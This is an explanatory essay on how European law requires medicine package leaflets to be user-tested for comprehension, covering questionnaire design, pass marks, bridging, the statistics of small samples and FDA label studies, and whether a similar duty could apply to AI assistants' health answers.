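# Mandatory comprehension testing: what medicine leaflets in Europe can teach about regulating AI assistants

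## What leaflet testing is and why it is considered for AI assistants

Leaflet testing, or user testing, checks whether ordinary people can use the printed information that comes with a medicine. An interviewer gives the leaflet to members of the public and asks them to find particular facts in it and explain those facts in their own words. Since 2005, European law has required companies to consult users in this way or an equivalent one. AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini now answer many of the questions that leaflets cover, which raises the question of whether a similar duty could apply to them.

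Sherwood's *User test*, a set of slides by an assessor at Sweden's medicines agency, contains an invented leaflet for a sore throat medicine. The leaflet tells readers to take special care if the sore throat has lasted more than five days or if they also have a headache, and to avoid alcohol during treatment. A company that wanted to sell such a medicine would have to show the authorities that lay readers could find warnings like these and say what they would do about them. If a man asks an AI assistant whether he can take the medicine with a glass of wine, the answer may well be correct, and it may be easier to read than the leaflet. But the testing duty that applies to the leaflet in the pack does not cover the assistant's answer, even when that answer repeats the leaflet's advice.

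### Who writes a leaflet and who approves it

The patient leaflet, which the law calls the package leaflet, is the folded sheet inside a medicine box. Directive 2001/83/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council (2001), the EU's main law on medicines for people, requires one in every pack unless the packaging carries all the necessary information.

The company that wants to sell the medicine writes the leaflet. It works from a longer technical document, the summary of product characteristics, which is mainly for doctors and pharmacists (Sorgenfrei, 2019, *Readability and comprehensibility of package leaflets*). The company submits both documents when it applies for a marketing authorisation, the licence to sell the medicine. The European Commission grants EU-wide licences for some medicines, and national agencies license the others. Espinasse's presentation on leaflet review lists the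 reviewers as patients, the European Medicines Agency and assessors from the member states. Once an authority has approved the leaflet, the company cannot change it without that authority's agreement.

A leaflet is therefore one fixed text for which one company is responsible, and an assessor can check it line by line against the technical summary.

### How testing became a duty

The method came from Australia, where the information designers David Sless and Rob Wiseman developed a procedure in the 1990s for testing documents on the people who would use them. Australian designers then applied it to medicine information. The European guideline on leaflet readability, published in September 1998, included an example test based on Sless and Wiseman's approach in an annex, but at that stage it was only advice.

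A directive of 1992 required leaflets to use clear and understandable terms, but companies did not have to produce evidence that readers understood them. Since an amendment in 2004, the directive's title on *Labelling and Package Leaflet* has required companies to consult the kinds of patient the medicine is meant for, and to use what they learn to make the leaflet "legible, clear and easy to use". The duty covers every authorisation granted after 30 October 2005. For older medicines, it applies only when the company makes significant changes to the leaflet.

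The law does not require user testing by name, and authorities can accept other methods. *Performance-based readability testing of participant information for a Phase 3 IVF trial* (Knapp, Raynor and colleagues, 2009) reports that nearly all companies chose user testing, and that several thousand leaflets were tested in the UK alone within four years. The paper also clears up a common misreading of the name by explaining that the test is of the information, not the users. Although the method was invented in Australia, *User testing of consumer medicine information in Australia* notes that Australian leaflets do not normally go through it.

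The EU has just replaced its medicines legislation. According to EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026), the new directive enters into force on 23 December 2026, but most of the reform applies only from December 2028. The 2001 directive should therefore keep governing most leaflets for about two more years.

### Three kinds of rule

The 2004 change is easier to understand if we distinguish three things a law can require of a firm that informs the public.

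A disclosure rule specifies which facts the firm must give. For leaflets these include contraindications (when a person must not take the medicine), warnings, interactions with other medicines and possible side effects. A presentation rule covers how the firm sets out those facts. The 1998 guideline recommended type of at least 8 points and sentences of no more than 20 words; the 2009 revision raised the minimum type size to 9 points and dropped the limit on sentence length. An official template also supplies standard headings and sentences. Under a comprehension rule, the firm must prove that people understood the information. This is a performance standard, which sets the required result and leaves the firm to find wording that achieves it.

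European leaflets are subject to all three, which can conflict. Effortmark's *Usability as a legal requirement*, a 2007 article by a British usability specialist, reports a talk by the leaflet researcher Karel van der Waarde, who estimated that a typical leaflet had about 1,600 words and that the template dictated about 450 of them. If readers have trouble with one of those 450, the company has little freedom to change it. In *How to Test Mandatory Text Templates*, Pander Maat, Lentz and Raynor (2015) pointed out that nobody had ever tested the template itself on users, ten years after testing became compulsory for the leaflets based on it.

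A deeper weakness of presentation rules is that a text can satisfy all of them and still be hard to understand, and the only way to find out is to ask readers. Knapp and colleagues illustrate this with readability formulas, which score a text largely by the length of its words and sentences. A sentence about an injection gets the same score when its words are reversed and it no longer means anything.

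A line under an AI assistant's chat box warning that answers may contain errors would satisfy a disclosure rule. A presentation rule is harder to write, because no regulator can prescribe the headings of an answer that does not exist yet. A comprehension rule leaves the wording open, which is the main reason leaflet testing looks like a promising model.

### From the text to the harm avoided

A leaflet prevents an injury only if a series of things go right:

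1. The text is correct.
2. It reaches the person.
3. The person finds the relevant fact.
4. The person understands it.
5. The person acts on it.
6. The person avoids harm as a result.

Any of these links can fail even when the others hold. Many hospital pharmacies throw away the packaging, including leaflets that may be perfectly clear, before the medicine reaches a patient. Van der Waarde showed his audience a picture of a large waste container full of such boxes and leaflets.

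People can also find a passage without understanding it. Knapp and colleagues gave 20 women the information sheet for a trial of fertility treatment and asked them, among other things, what it said about follicle stimulating hormone, one of the hormones involved. All 20 found the passage, but only nine could explain it. After the researchers rewrote and redesigned the sheet, they tested it on 20 other women, who could all find the answer and explain it.

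It is harder to see in an interview whether people can act on what they understand. Effortmark describes a test of a leaflet that said to keep a medical cream below 25 degrees Celsius. People found the instruction easily but did not know whether it meant the fridge or an ordinary cupboard.

A user test covers the middle of this chain. It directly measures whether readers can find and understand information in the leaflet. It begins with the leaflet already in the reader's hands, so it cannot show whether the leaflet gets there, and checking that the text is correct is the assessors' job. There is some disagreement about how far the test also covers action. Sherwood tells assessors that understanding "means acting properly", and a good interviewer does ask what the reader would do. Van der Waarde complained that the tests in use concentrate on understanding and leave out action. Even at its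 best, the interview records what a healthy volunteer in a quiet room expects to do, which is not the same as what that person does at home with a fever. The test is further still from measuring harm. A score from a few interviews is at most a surrogate outcome for harm, meaning an easily measured substitute for the outcome that matters.

### How an assistant produces an answer

An AI assistant has no approved text to hand out. It writes each answer using a large language model, a program trained on a vast amount of text to predict how a passage continues. The program treats the conversation as one long passage, which includes the company's standing instructions, everything the user has typed, and sometimes notes from earlier chats or pages from a web search. It computes a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that could come next. The software picks one, usually with some randomness,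 adds it to the passage and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Two people with the same problem can therefore get different answers. They may have worded the question differently or included different details, a random choice early on may have changed the rest of the answer, or the company may have replaced the model between the two conversations.

No assessor reads an assistant's answer before the user does, so its correctness is uncertain every time. The information also depends on the user. The sore-throat leaflet includes its headache warning for everybody, whereas an assistant may give it only if the user mentions a headache or the assistant asks about one. However, a user who asks an assistant a direct question gets a reply to it without having to search through 1,600 words. Users could well find information more easily with an assistant than in the leaflet, but get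 information that is less reliable or complete.

### How many people ask

The best figures are for health. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) surveyed 3,488 US adults in June 2026 for *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* and found that 34% use chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes. A quarter of all adults use them to work out what is causing symptoms, 22% to get information about treatments, and 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) gives nearly the same total, 32% over the past year. Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* (2026) reports that 51% of US adults do not use chatbots at all, so roughly two-thirds of those who do must be asking about their health.

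The best recent figures on using AI for money and law are British, and they measure different things. Verian's *Nearly seven in ten Britons use AI for at least one purpose*, a poll from December 2025, found that 21% of adults in Great Britain use AI tools for legal, financial or personal advice. In September 2025 the consumer organisation Which? asked people who use AI search tools how often they use them in place of a professional. Of these, 19% answered "often" or "always" for healthcare professionals, 17% for financial advisers and 13% for lawyers. *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs*, by the UK law reform charity JUSTICE, reports that of 1,428 survey respondents who had had a legal dispute in the previous two years, 233 (16.3%) had turned to a chatbot for help with it.

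In the survey by Kikuchi and colleagues, 47% of people who use chatbots for health called the information extremely or very helpful, and another 48% called it somewhat helpful. These ratings are not evidence that users understood the information, because a person who has misread an answer can still find it very helpful.

People who ask chatbots about health tend to be younger and more educated than the people who take the most medicine. Among US adults under 30, 44% use chatbots for health, against 17% of those aged 65 and over, and college graduates do so about twice as often as people who did not go beyond high school. Sorgenfrei cites a European survey from 2013 to 2015 in which 21.9% of people aged 15 to 24 had taken a prescription medicine in the past two weeks, compared with 87.1% of those aged 75 and over. Medicine use was also higher among people with little schooling. The two surveys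 were done about a decade apart on different continents, so the comparison is rough, but a panel of typical chatbot users would probably leave out many of the readers for whom misunderstanding a warning is most dangerous.

### An argument by analogy

The medicines directive gives regulators no power over a chatbot's answers, so the case for testing assistants rests on an analogy with leaflets. In both cases, members of the public rely on a company's text to decide what to do, often with nobody at hand to ask. The most troublesome difference is that a medicine company tests one finished document, which is the same for every patient. The developer of an assistant would have to choose which questions to ask, on which subjects and in whose words, and then show that the answers people got during the test were a fair sample of those that other people would get later.

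## How a medicine leaflet is tested under European law

Three provisions in the 2001 directive require a medicine company to test its finished leaflet on readers. Under Article 59(3), the leaflet must reflect consultations with "target patient groups", the kinds of people who will use the medicine. Under Article 61(1), the company must give the results to the authority that decides on its application. Article 63(2) treats comprehension only as a means to correct action, since its aim is a leaflet clear enough for users "to act appropriately, when necessary with the help of health professionals".

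None of these articles mentions an interview, a number of readers, or a pass mark (the share of readers who must find and understand an item before the authority accepts the leaflet). Those details came from guidance. The European Commission's *Guidance concerning consultations with target patient groups for the package leaflet* (2006) called user testing only "one of the possible ways" to comply. The Commission's *Guideline on the readability of the labelling and package leaflet* (2009), which is still in use, describes the interview procedure in an annex, only as an illustration. Romania's National Medicines Agency, in *Decision no 6* (2010), told companies that its version of the guidance was not legally mandatory.

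Companies nevertheless treated the example as the rule. *User testing* (Beime, Lawrence and Rieke, 2007) explained that they did so because the interview was the only method that any guideline described, so a company that used it could expect the authorities to accept the result. In its *Instructions on the readability and simplicity testing of the package leaflet* (2026), the Croatian medicines agency, HALMED, now tells companies how many rounds and readers it expects.

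### Choosing the messages and writing the questions

The company begins by listing the leaflet's critical messages, which are the facts that could lead to serious harm if readers misunderstood them. The European Commission expects the list to cover what the medicine is for, how to take it, and significant side effects and warnings. HALMED adds use during pregnancy and breastfeeding, and any risk that people will handle, prepare or store the medicine wrongly. The company has to settle the list before the interviews start, because otherwise it could drop any message that readers misunderstood.

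The list then becomes a questionnaire, usually of 12 to 15 questions. Beime and colleagues, who worked for a German testing firm, published their standard plan. For a medicine taken by mouth, it has two questions on side effects and one each on ten other subjects, including contraindications, interactions, dosage, overdose and storage. Up to three more can be added if the medicine requires them. Readers therefore answer only two or three questions about side effects, however many the leaflet lists. The European Commission allows a longer questionnaire for medicines with serious safety issues, but wants no interview to last more than 45 minutes, because people get tired.

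Much depends on how the questions are worded. The invented sore throat leaflet, for example, advises against alcohol because the medicine already makes people tired. A bad question would be "Should you avoid alcohol while taking this medicine?" A reader who guesses has an even chance of being right, and one who looks for the word "alcohol" can find the line without understanding it. A better question would be "You are taking this medicine and a friend offers you a glass of wine. What would you do, and why?" To answer it, the reader has to recognise that the passage on alcohol applies, decide what to do and explain why.

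Sherwood warns assessors about other weak questions. If the right answer is "talk to your doctor", people can give it without opening the leaflet. The expected answer to "What should you do if you are allergic to any ingredient?" is not to take the medicine, but someone who imagines having already swallowed a tablet could sensibly reply that they would ring for help. Even specialists write weak questions. One of the sample questions from Beime and colleagues, "Is this medicine safe to be taken by a pregnant woman?", can be answered with a yes or a no.

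The questions come in a different order from the leaflet, so that readers cannot just work down the page. The company also writes down the expected answer to each question in advance, so that interviewers all mark to the same standard.

Beime and colleagues wanted firms to test the questionnaire too, and complained that the official guidelines barely covered this. One of their checks puts the same questions to people with and without medical knowledge. Both groups should find the same questions difficult. Another check deliberately makes about half of the passages that the questions cover harder to understand, for instance by replacing "accumulation of fluid" with "oedema". If the scores for those passages do not fall, the questions are not sensitive enough to detect a badly written leaflet.

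### Interviews in rounds of ten

The readers should resemble the people who will take the medicine, or their carers if someone else gives it to them. They do not need to have the illness as long as they can imagine needing the treatment. Doctors, nurses and pharmacists may not take part. *Best practice guidance on patient information leaflets (PILs)*, from the UK medicines regulator (MHRA), normally also excludes people who already know the medicine, and bars anyone from taking part more than once in six months.

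The European Commission asks companies to include some people who find written information difficult and some who do not use documents at work, on the principle that information the least able can use will help everyone. It suggests recruiting readers at community centres, patient support groups and parent and toddler groups. Beime and colleagues, however, advised leaving out people with a fundamentally negative attitude to leaflets. Leaving them out probably makes interviews smoother, but it also removes some of the patients least likely to persevere with a confusing page.

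A pilot with two or three people shows whether the questions work. In the main test, each reader sits alone with an interviewer and receives a full-colour mock-up of the leaflet, on the same kind of paper as the real one. They may read it all before the interviewer asks the questions aloud. For each question, the reader has to find the relevant passage and explain it in their own words. They keep the leaflet throughout, so they do not need to memorise it. The interviewer also notes where people get lost, which often reveals a misleading heading. For medicines with a complicated device, the European Commission encourages companies to supply a dummy so readers can show how they would use it, which is the closest the test comes to observing action directly.

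After a round of ten interviews, the writers revise any passages that caused trouble and test the new version on ten people who have not seen the leaflet before. They repeat this until a round goes well. They then test the same text on ten more people, so 20 people in total read the final version.

The usual target is for 90% of readers to find each item and for 90% of those to understand it. This means 81% of all readers must do both, which the European Commission translates into 16 out of 20. A sample that small has a wide margin of error. However, each question must meet the target separately, so a company cannot make up for a misunderstood overdose warning with perfect scores on storage.

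Under the Commission's revised guideline of 2009, the 16 successful readers can be different people for each question. Beime and colleagues had feared that the draft would require the same 16 people to answer everything correctly, which they thought would turn the test into an examination of the readers.

National practice may also be looser about how many readers test the final wording. HALMED asks for a pilot and at least two rounds of ten readers, and allows changes to the text between rounds. A company that ran only two rounds and changed a warning between them could test the final wording on ten readers instead of 20.

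### What the authority checks

The company includes a report of the test in its licence application. The report contains the questionnaire, the leaflet before and after revision, a description of the readers, their answers, the problems they had and what the company did about them. The MHRA does not want individual participants' scores, because the test assesses the leaflet. It also counts an answer as a failure if the interviewer recorded that the reader found it only "with difficulty".

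An MHRA assessor first checks the leaflet against the legal requirements and judges its layout and wording. The assessor then decides which safety messages are essential for the medicine and compares them with the company's list. This comparison matters because the company chooses the messages, writes the questions and pays for the interviews, and a leaflet can easily pass a test that doesn't cover its worst paragraph. After that, the assessor checks whether the readers were suitable and whether they found and understood the answers.

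When several EU countries are to approve the same leaflet, an assessor from one lead country reviews the test for all of them. Sherwood advises assessors to read the spontaneous comments closely and to expect a reason whenever a company ignores one. She also lists excuses they should not accept. Some companies argue that the leaflet follows the official template, but the template is only the minimum. Some argue that nobody has complained in the many years the medicine has been on the market, but Sherwood replies that perhaps nobody has read the leaflet. Others argue that the doctor will explain everything, but patients forget, and side effects can appear weeks after the appointment. Oddly, in the procedure she describes, assessors comment on what readers thought of the layout but do not see or assess the final layout themselves.

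### A worked example

Raynor and Bryant (2013), in *European Public Assessment Report (EPAR) summaries for the public*, published the results of a user test question by question. The document tested was a one- to two-page summary, not a leaflet. In it, the European Medicines Agency explained to the public why it had approved Bondronat, which treats high blood calcium caused by cancer, and bone problems in people whose breast cancer has spread to the bone. No law required a test of the summary, but the agency had a patient review each summary for readability before publication, so this one had already passed a check that relied on a reader's opinion.

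Two pharmacists chose 19 points of information, and interviewers questioned 40 members of the public about them in four rounds, with a different group of ten in each. The groups were similar in age and had the same mix of men and women and of educational levels. One group read the original leaflet on paper, and another read a revised paper version. Of the other two groups, one read the original on a screen and the other read a revised on-screen version.

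The original met the target on only 6 of the 19 points, both on paper and on screen. The revised versions met it on 14 points on paper and 16 on screen.

| Question | Original: found / understood (of 10) | Change to the text | Revised: found / understood (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can the tablets do to the food pipe? | 10 / 0 | Explained the problem in both places where it came up, and linked it to what patients should do | 10 / 10 |
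| What is the purpose of this report? | 7 / 0 | Moved the answer from a box in italics into the main text, under its own heading | 9 / 9 |
| Who made the decision? | 10 / 1 | Explained who sits on the committee | 9 / 9 |
| When is the medicine used in breast cancer? | 9 / 4 | Split a long sentence full of brackets into headings and bullet points | 10 / 7 |
| How many people on a drip got a fever? | 10 / 3 | Listed the side effects as bullet points, with the drip and the tablets separate | 10 / 8 |
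| How many people on tablets got an inflamed food pipe? | 10 / 5 | Simplified the way the frequency was written | 10 / 9 |

All ten readers of the original found the passage about the food pipe, but none could explain what the tablets might do to it. Most of them told the interviewers they had no problem with the language, so a survey asking whether the summary was clear would not have revealed the fault.

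The writers also gave the summary six numbered headings and a short list of contents. They replaced technical words with plain ones, such as "hypercalcaemia" with "high calcium levels". One participant predicted that people would skip the box in italics at the top because they would think it was "the boring bit".

Some of the changes made the leaflet less precise. The original gave the frequency of an inflamed food pipe as "between 1 and 10 patients in a hundred", and the revision made it "less than 1 in 10 people". More readers understood the new wording, but it would also be true of a side effect that affects one person in a million. A comprehension score doesn't measure this loss of information, so somebody also has to check the simplified text against the medical facts.

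Other passages did not improve. In the original leaflet, ten people found the explanation of how Bondronat prevents fractures and nine understood it, but in the revised paper version only eight found it and seven understood it. Making a warning easier to find can also turn a pass into a failure, as happened with the question about who cannot take the tablets, a critical message. Eight people understood the answer in each paper version. The original passed because nine people had found the passage and only one of them did not understand it, while the revision failed because all ten had found it and two did not understand it.

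Neither revised version would have been ready for approval as a leaflet. Even by the simpler standard of 16 in 20, or 8 in 10, the paper version fell short on two questions and the screen version on three, so the writers would have had to revise and test again. Raynor and Bryant both held positions at Luto Research, the firm that carried out the interviews and stood to benefit if the method looked useful. But they also reported failures, including passages that got worse, which makes their account more credible.

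### When a company can avoid a full test

Since 2006 the European Commission has listed four situations in which a company must always consult users: the medicine has a new active substance, its legal status has changed (for example, from prescription to over-the-counter sale), it comes in a new presentation, or it has particularly critical safety issues. For many other medicines, the company can rely on a test of a similar leaflet. Regulators call this bridging, and they call the tested leaflet the parent and the untested one the daughter.

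In MHRA's examples, a company that has tested the leaflet for diazepam oral solution can normally bridge to the leaflet for diazepam tablets, because the drug and the warnings are the same. The leaflet for an inhaler containing salbutamol, an asthma drug, can have two parent leaflets: one for salbutamol taken by mouth, which covers the drug, and one for a different drug in an identical inhaler, which covers the device. Bridging is also normally acceptable between medicines of the same class, such as beta-blockers. It is not normally acceptable between the epilepsy drugs valproate, lamotrigine and phenytoin, because they work in different ways and need different warnings.

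The daughter leaflet must also share the parent's design, layout and writing style, because readers' test results depend on these as much as on the words. The company writes a bridging report that compares the two leaflets and explains why the parent's questions cover the daughter's critical messages. HALMED also wants proof that an authority assessed the parent's test favourably, although the company does not have to submit the test itself. Sherwood is sceptical when a company claims three or more parents, because passages that worked in separate leaflets still have to fit together in one. She wonders whether a new test would sometimes be easier.

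Bridging spares companies from repeating nearly identical interviews, which is useful to makers of generic medicines, who must also show compliance. But it also means that a leaflet can go into the box without any lay person having tried to use it. The argument for bridging depends on the leaflets being similar, and the Bondronat test gives some reason for caution, because modest changes in layout and wording raised some scores from 0 to 10.

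If most of a leaflet resembles its parent but one part is new, the company can run a focus test, which covers only that part. This test needs the same number and mix of readers as a full test but fewer questions, so the MHRA let companies add it to a session they are already holding for another medicine. A later change of a word or phrase in a tested section does not require a new test, but a large block of new safety advice or a switch from a flat sheet to a booklet usually requires further evidence.

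The European Commission normally considers a test in one language of the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) to be enough, which also saves companies work. When a leaflet goes through one of the shared European procedures, the authorities agree only the English text during the scientific assessment, and the company translates it afterwards. The Commission asks for translations to be faithful without being so literal that they sound unnatural, but it does not ask for them to be tested. HALMED, the Croatian medicines agency, accepts a test in any of these languages, so a patient in Zagreb may be reading a Croatian leaflet that was tested only in its English version. The rules leave the company to review whether the translation is still understandable.

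### Who runs the tests and what they cost

The company pays for the test and can do the interviews itself, but many companies hire specialist firms. Beime and colleagues recommended that these firms also help answer the authority's questions and rewrite the leaflet, since their interviewers have seen where readers struggle. This makes sense editorially, but it means that the same firm may improve a leaflet, test it and defend the result for a client who wants it to pass.

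Reliable prices for a complete test are hard to find. Raynor and Bryant paid each participant £20 for travel and other expenses, or £400 for the 20 readers who see a final leaflet. The time of interviewers, writers and designers must cost far more. Beime and colleagues said only that testing in English might be slightly more expensive than in other languages. The regulator HALMED includes the review of a test in its fee for a marketing authorisation, but charges for a test that a company submits later as a change to an existing licence.

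### The British version

The UK has kept the duty since leaving the EU. Under regulation 260(3) of its Human Medicines Regulations 2012, leaflets must be legible, clear and easy to use, and companies must consult target patient groups to make sure they are. Like the European directive, the regulation does not prescribe a method. The UK regulator, the MHRA, uses the same pass mark of 16 readers out of 20 and applies it to each question separately, though it promises some flexibility. Its guidance on when to test again is more specific than the European Commission's, which refers generally to significant changes to the leaflet. The MHRA lists changes such as a smaller type size or text that has moved.

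### The 2026 reform and electronic leaflets

According to EPTRI, the European Parliament gave final approval to the EU's pharmaceutical reform on 25 November 2026, and the texts appeared in the Official Journal on 3 December as Regulation 2026/2648 and Directive 2026/2649. Leaflets fall under the directive, which each member state must write into its own law. Before the adoption, the intellectual property firm D Young & Co wrote that member states would have 24 months to do this. The 2001 directive applies in the meantime.

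The new directive will replace the old one, so the duty to consult patients will continue only if the new text includes it. EPTRI's account of the reform reports no change to the duty, but this is weak evidence because the account concentrates on medicines for children. Companies should not assume that the wording or the guidance will stay the same.

The move to electronic leaflets is the change most likely to affect testing. The European Parliament's *Revision of the EU pharmaceutical legislation*, a summary of the plans, describes an "awareness card" for antimicrobials, such as antibiotics. A company that supplied the leaflet electronically would have to print this card on paper. Legislators therefore expected that some patients would no longer find a leaflet in the box.

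A test on paper may not be a good guide to how well people use the same text on a screen. The original Bondronat summary passed on six points on paper and six on screen, but only three points passed in both. All ten readers in each group found the number of people who got a fever from the drip, but three understood it on paper and nine on screen. With groups this small, some of these differences could be due to chance. Raynor and Bryant also found that the best layout was two columns on paper and a single column on screen. One participant, who had no computer, pointed out that an electronic version would be of little use to them.

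## What a pass in a small comprehension test proves

The European pass mark requires 90% of readers to find each item and 90% of those to understand it. For 20 readers, that is 16.2 people (0.9 × 0.9 × 20), which the European Commission rounds down to 16.

The rounding creates a second, easier standard. An assessor who applied the two percentages strictly would never accept 16 out of 20. If 18 readers find a warning, 17 of them have to understand it, because 16 out of 18 is only 89%. If all 20 find it, 18 have to understand it. A warning that all 20 find and 16 understand therefore meets the guideline's headcount, even though only 80% of the readers who found it understood it.

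Knapp and colleagues describe another version, in which at least 8 out of 10 readers must succeed in each of two rounds. They attribute it to EU legislation, but the directive contains no such numbers. Under the guideline's annex, companies are to test until one group of ten gives satisfactory results and then see whether the criteria are "also met in this further 10", but a note in brackets gives the total as 20 participants. If nine readers succeed in one round and seven in the other, the item passes when the rounds are pooled but fails if each round needs eight. Pooling is probably the right reading, because the annex's section on success criteria requires 16 out of 20 and does not mention rounds.

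### How often good and bad leaflets pass

Suppose a share *p* of everyone who will ever use a medicine would find and understand a particular warning. If 20 of them, picked at random, take the test, the number who succeed follows a binomial distribution. The chance of exactly *k* successes is C(20, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(20 − *k*), where C(20, *k*) is the number of ways of choosing *k* people out of 20. The chance of a pass is the sum of these chances for *k* from 16 to 20.

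| Share of all users who would find and understand the item | Chance of at least 16 out of 20 | Chance of at least 8 out of 10 in both rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 96% | 86% |
| 80% | 63% | 46% |
| 70% | 24% | 15% |
| 60% | 5% | 3% |
| 50% | 0.6% | 0.3% |

A warning that half of all users would miss or misunderstand nearly always fails the test. The test is much less reliable near the pass mark. A warning that 70% of users would find and understand still passes about one time in four, and one that exactly 80% would find and understand fails more than a third of the time.

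If 16 out of 20 readers succeed, the exact 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true success rates that fit the result, runs from about 56% to 94%. Even 20 out of 20 is compatible with a true success rate as low as 83%. The real uncertainty is larger, because these intervals assume that the readers are a random sample of future patients, whereas companies recruit volunteers at places like community centres.

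A leaflet also has to pass on every question, which is harder than passing on any one. If 90% of users would understand each of 15 items, the leaflet would have a 95.7% chance of passing on each item. If results for different items were independent, its chance of passing the whole test would be only about 52% (0.957 to the power of 15). In practice the same 20 people answer every question, and someone who struggles with one passage is likely to struggle with others, so failures cluster and the true chance is somewhat higher. A company that wants to be fairly sure of passing the first time needs a leaflet that about 95% of users would understand on each point. This is a strength of the European rule, because it gives companies a reason to aim well above 80%.

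But a pass on every question shows little about how much any one reader understood. The 16 readers who answer correctly can be different people for each question, so a leaflet could pass a 15-question test even if every one of the 20 readers got three answers wrong. The fertility trial sheet that Knapp and colleagues rewrote had a similar result. At least 17 of the 20 women understood each of the 21 points in the new version, enough for a clear pass, but only ten got all 21 right, compared with two who read the original sheet.

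### Testing until the leaflet passes

All of these calculations are for a single test of a fixed text, but a company revises its leaflet and tests again until it passes. This can make a pass mean more, because the writers concentrate on the passages that failed. When writers revised the Bondronat summary's passage about the food pipe, the number of people who understood it rose from none of ten to all ten, and luck can't plausibly explain a change that large.

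Repeating the test also gives a bad passage more chances to pass by chance alone. Suppose only 70% of users would understand a warning, and the writer's edits between tests don't change that. The warning has a 24% chance of passing a single test with 20 readers, but a 56% chance of passing at least one if the company runs three.

The order of the rounds adds a subtler bias. The company keeps testing until ten readers do well, then counts those ten towards the final 20, although it picked that round because it went well. Once our 70% warning has scored at least 8 in the first ten, it has an even chance of reaching 16 out of 20, compared with a 38% chance of scoring at least 8 in the second ten alone. An assessor should therefore give most weight to the last ten readers, who saw a text that nobody changed afterwards, and should ask how many rounds came before them.

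The test is far better at finding faults than at proving that a leaflet is clear. A fault that affects half of all readers will show up at least once in practically every group of ten, and one that affects a fifth will show up in 89% of groups. The interviewer can then ask what went wrong, which is often more useful than the score. The European Commission calls user testing "a development tool", and Sherwood tells assessors that a test does not improve a leaflet but can show which areas need work.

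A small test will usually miss a rare misunderstanding. If one patient in a hundred would misread a dose, about four out of five tests with 20 readers would include no one who misreads it. Among a million people taking the medicine, 10,000 would misread the dose.

### A separate target for each message

American regulators use much larger studies when a company wants to sell a medicine without a prescription. The buyer may have no doctor or pharmacist to ask, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can require evidence that people understand the label on the pack. The FDA's *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2010) explains how to obtain that evidence. Like the European guideline, it is not binding.

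Before the study begins, the company identifies the messages with the greatest clinical consequences and sets a target comprehension rate for each. The more serious a mistake would be, the higher the target should be. To pass, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval must be above the target, so a small study needs a higher score than a large one. With a target of 90%, 20 readers are too few, because even a perfect score has a lower bound of 83%. The smallest study that could pass would have 36 readers, all of whom would have to answer correctly. If 95% of users understood the message, a company would need roughly 250 readers to have a good chance of showing that more than 90% did.

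The FDA wants the sample to include people with limited reading skills, and wants companies to measure those skills with a short test because years of schooling are a poor guide to how well someone reads. It also recommends small pilot studies to improve the wording before the large study. The American procedure separates finding faults from certifying the result, while the European test is meant to do both with the same few readers.

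The two systems also disagree about whether to ask readers what they would do. European interviewers should ask, but the FDA advises against questions about what people intend to do, because it considers behaviour a matter for other studies. Its sample questions are about other people. In one, the interviewer asks whether it would be okay for John, who has diabetes, to take the drug, and then asks why.

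### The naloxone label

The drug naloxone can reverse an opioid overdose. Manufacturers told the FDA that the cost and effort of consumer studies discouraged them from applying to sell it without a prescription, so the agency took the unusual step of writing a model label and commissioning the study itself. The FDA's *Comprehension for OTC Naloxone (CONFER) Pivotal Label Comprehension Study* reports interviews with 710 people in 2018. Of these, 430 were opioid users or their friends and relatives, 140 were teenagers and 140 were other adults. A third of the 710 had low literacy.

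Each participant read the label, imagined having to use the drug on a friend and talked through what they would do. The interviewer then asked about a series of imaginary emergencies. The label met its targets for six of the eight main messages.

| Message | Target for the lower bound | All readers (95% interval) | Readers with low literacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check for an overdose | 85% | 95.8% (94.0–97.1) | 91.6% |
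| Give the first dose | 85% | 98.2% (96.9–99.0) | 94.9% |
| Call 911 immediately | 90% | 90.3% (87.9–92.4), missed | 81.4% |
| Check, give a dose and call 911 | 85% | 81.1% (78.0–83.9), missed | 67.5% |
| Repeat the dose every 2–3 minutes if needed | 85% | 93.8% (91.8–95.5) | 86.9% |
| Stay until help arrives | 85% | 91.1% (88.8–93.1) | 83.1% |
| The drug is for opioid overdose | 80% | 96.5% (94.9–97.7) | 93.2% |
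| Signs of an overdose | 80% | 94.5% (92.6–96.1) | 87.3% |

The score for calling 911 missed the 90% target because its lower bound was 87.9%, even though the score itself was 90.3%. About 14 more correct answers would have been enough to pass. Nearly one reader in five got at least one of the first three steps wrong, usually because they did not mention calling 911 or would have waited first. Only 74.6% of readers got all five steps of the emergency instructions right.

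The FDA accepted the label anyway, and some of its reasons are weak. It argued that the scoring had been very strict, but its reviewers found only three answers on calling 911 that they could change to correct. They also noted that 22 of the 69 people who failed on this point mentioned calling 911 when answering two later questions, but that still leaves 47 who did not. A better reason is that overdose deaths had doubled in six years, and almost everyone understood that they should give the drug. The agency asked companies to look for clearer wording about 911, but let them use the tested wording if they found nothing better.

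A pass mark means little without the marking rules, because scoring decisions affect these figures a great deal. The study counted "acceptable" answers as successes alongside fully correct ones. When asked about the drug's purpose, 96.5% gave at least an acceptable answer, but only 60.1% gave a fully correct one.

### How an average hides a dangerous failure

The eight naloxone scores average about 93%, but that figure does not show that a third of readers with low literacy failed to put the first three steps together. An average gives a mistake about calling an ambulance the same weight as any other, and a high score on one message can offset a low score on another.

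The *Pilot label comprehension study for an over-the-counter combined oral contraceptive pill* (2022) shows the same problem on a smaller scale. It tested a draft label on 163 people aged 12 to 49. At least 95% understood each of the 11 main messages except the warning for people who have had a blood clot, which 89% understood. The study concluded that participants understood what they needed to know to use the pill safely without a clinician. That conclusion is too generous, because about 18 of the 163 misunderstood the clot warning, which may be the most important line on the label for someone with a history of clots.

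The European rule avoids averaging, but it sets the same pass mark for every question. Under the 16-out-of-20 standard, the naloxone label would have passed on all eight messages, even the three-step sequence, and the contraceptive label would have passed on the clot warning.

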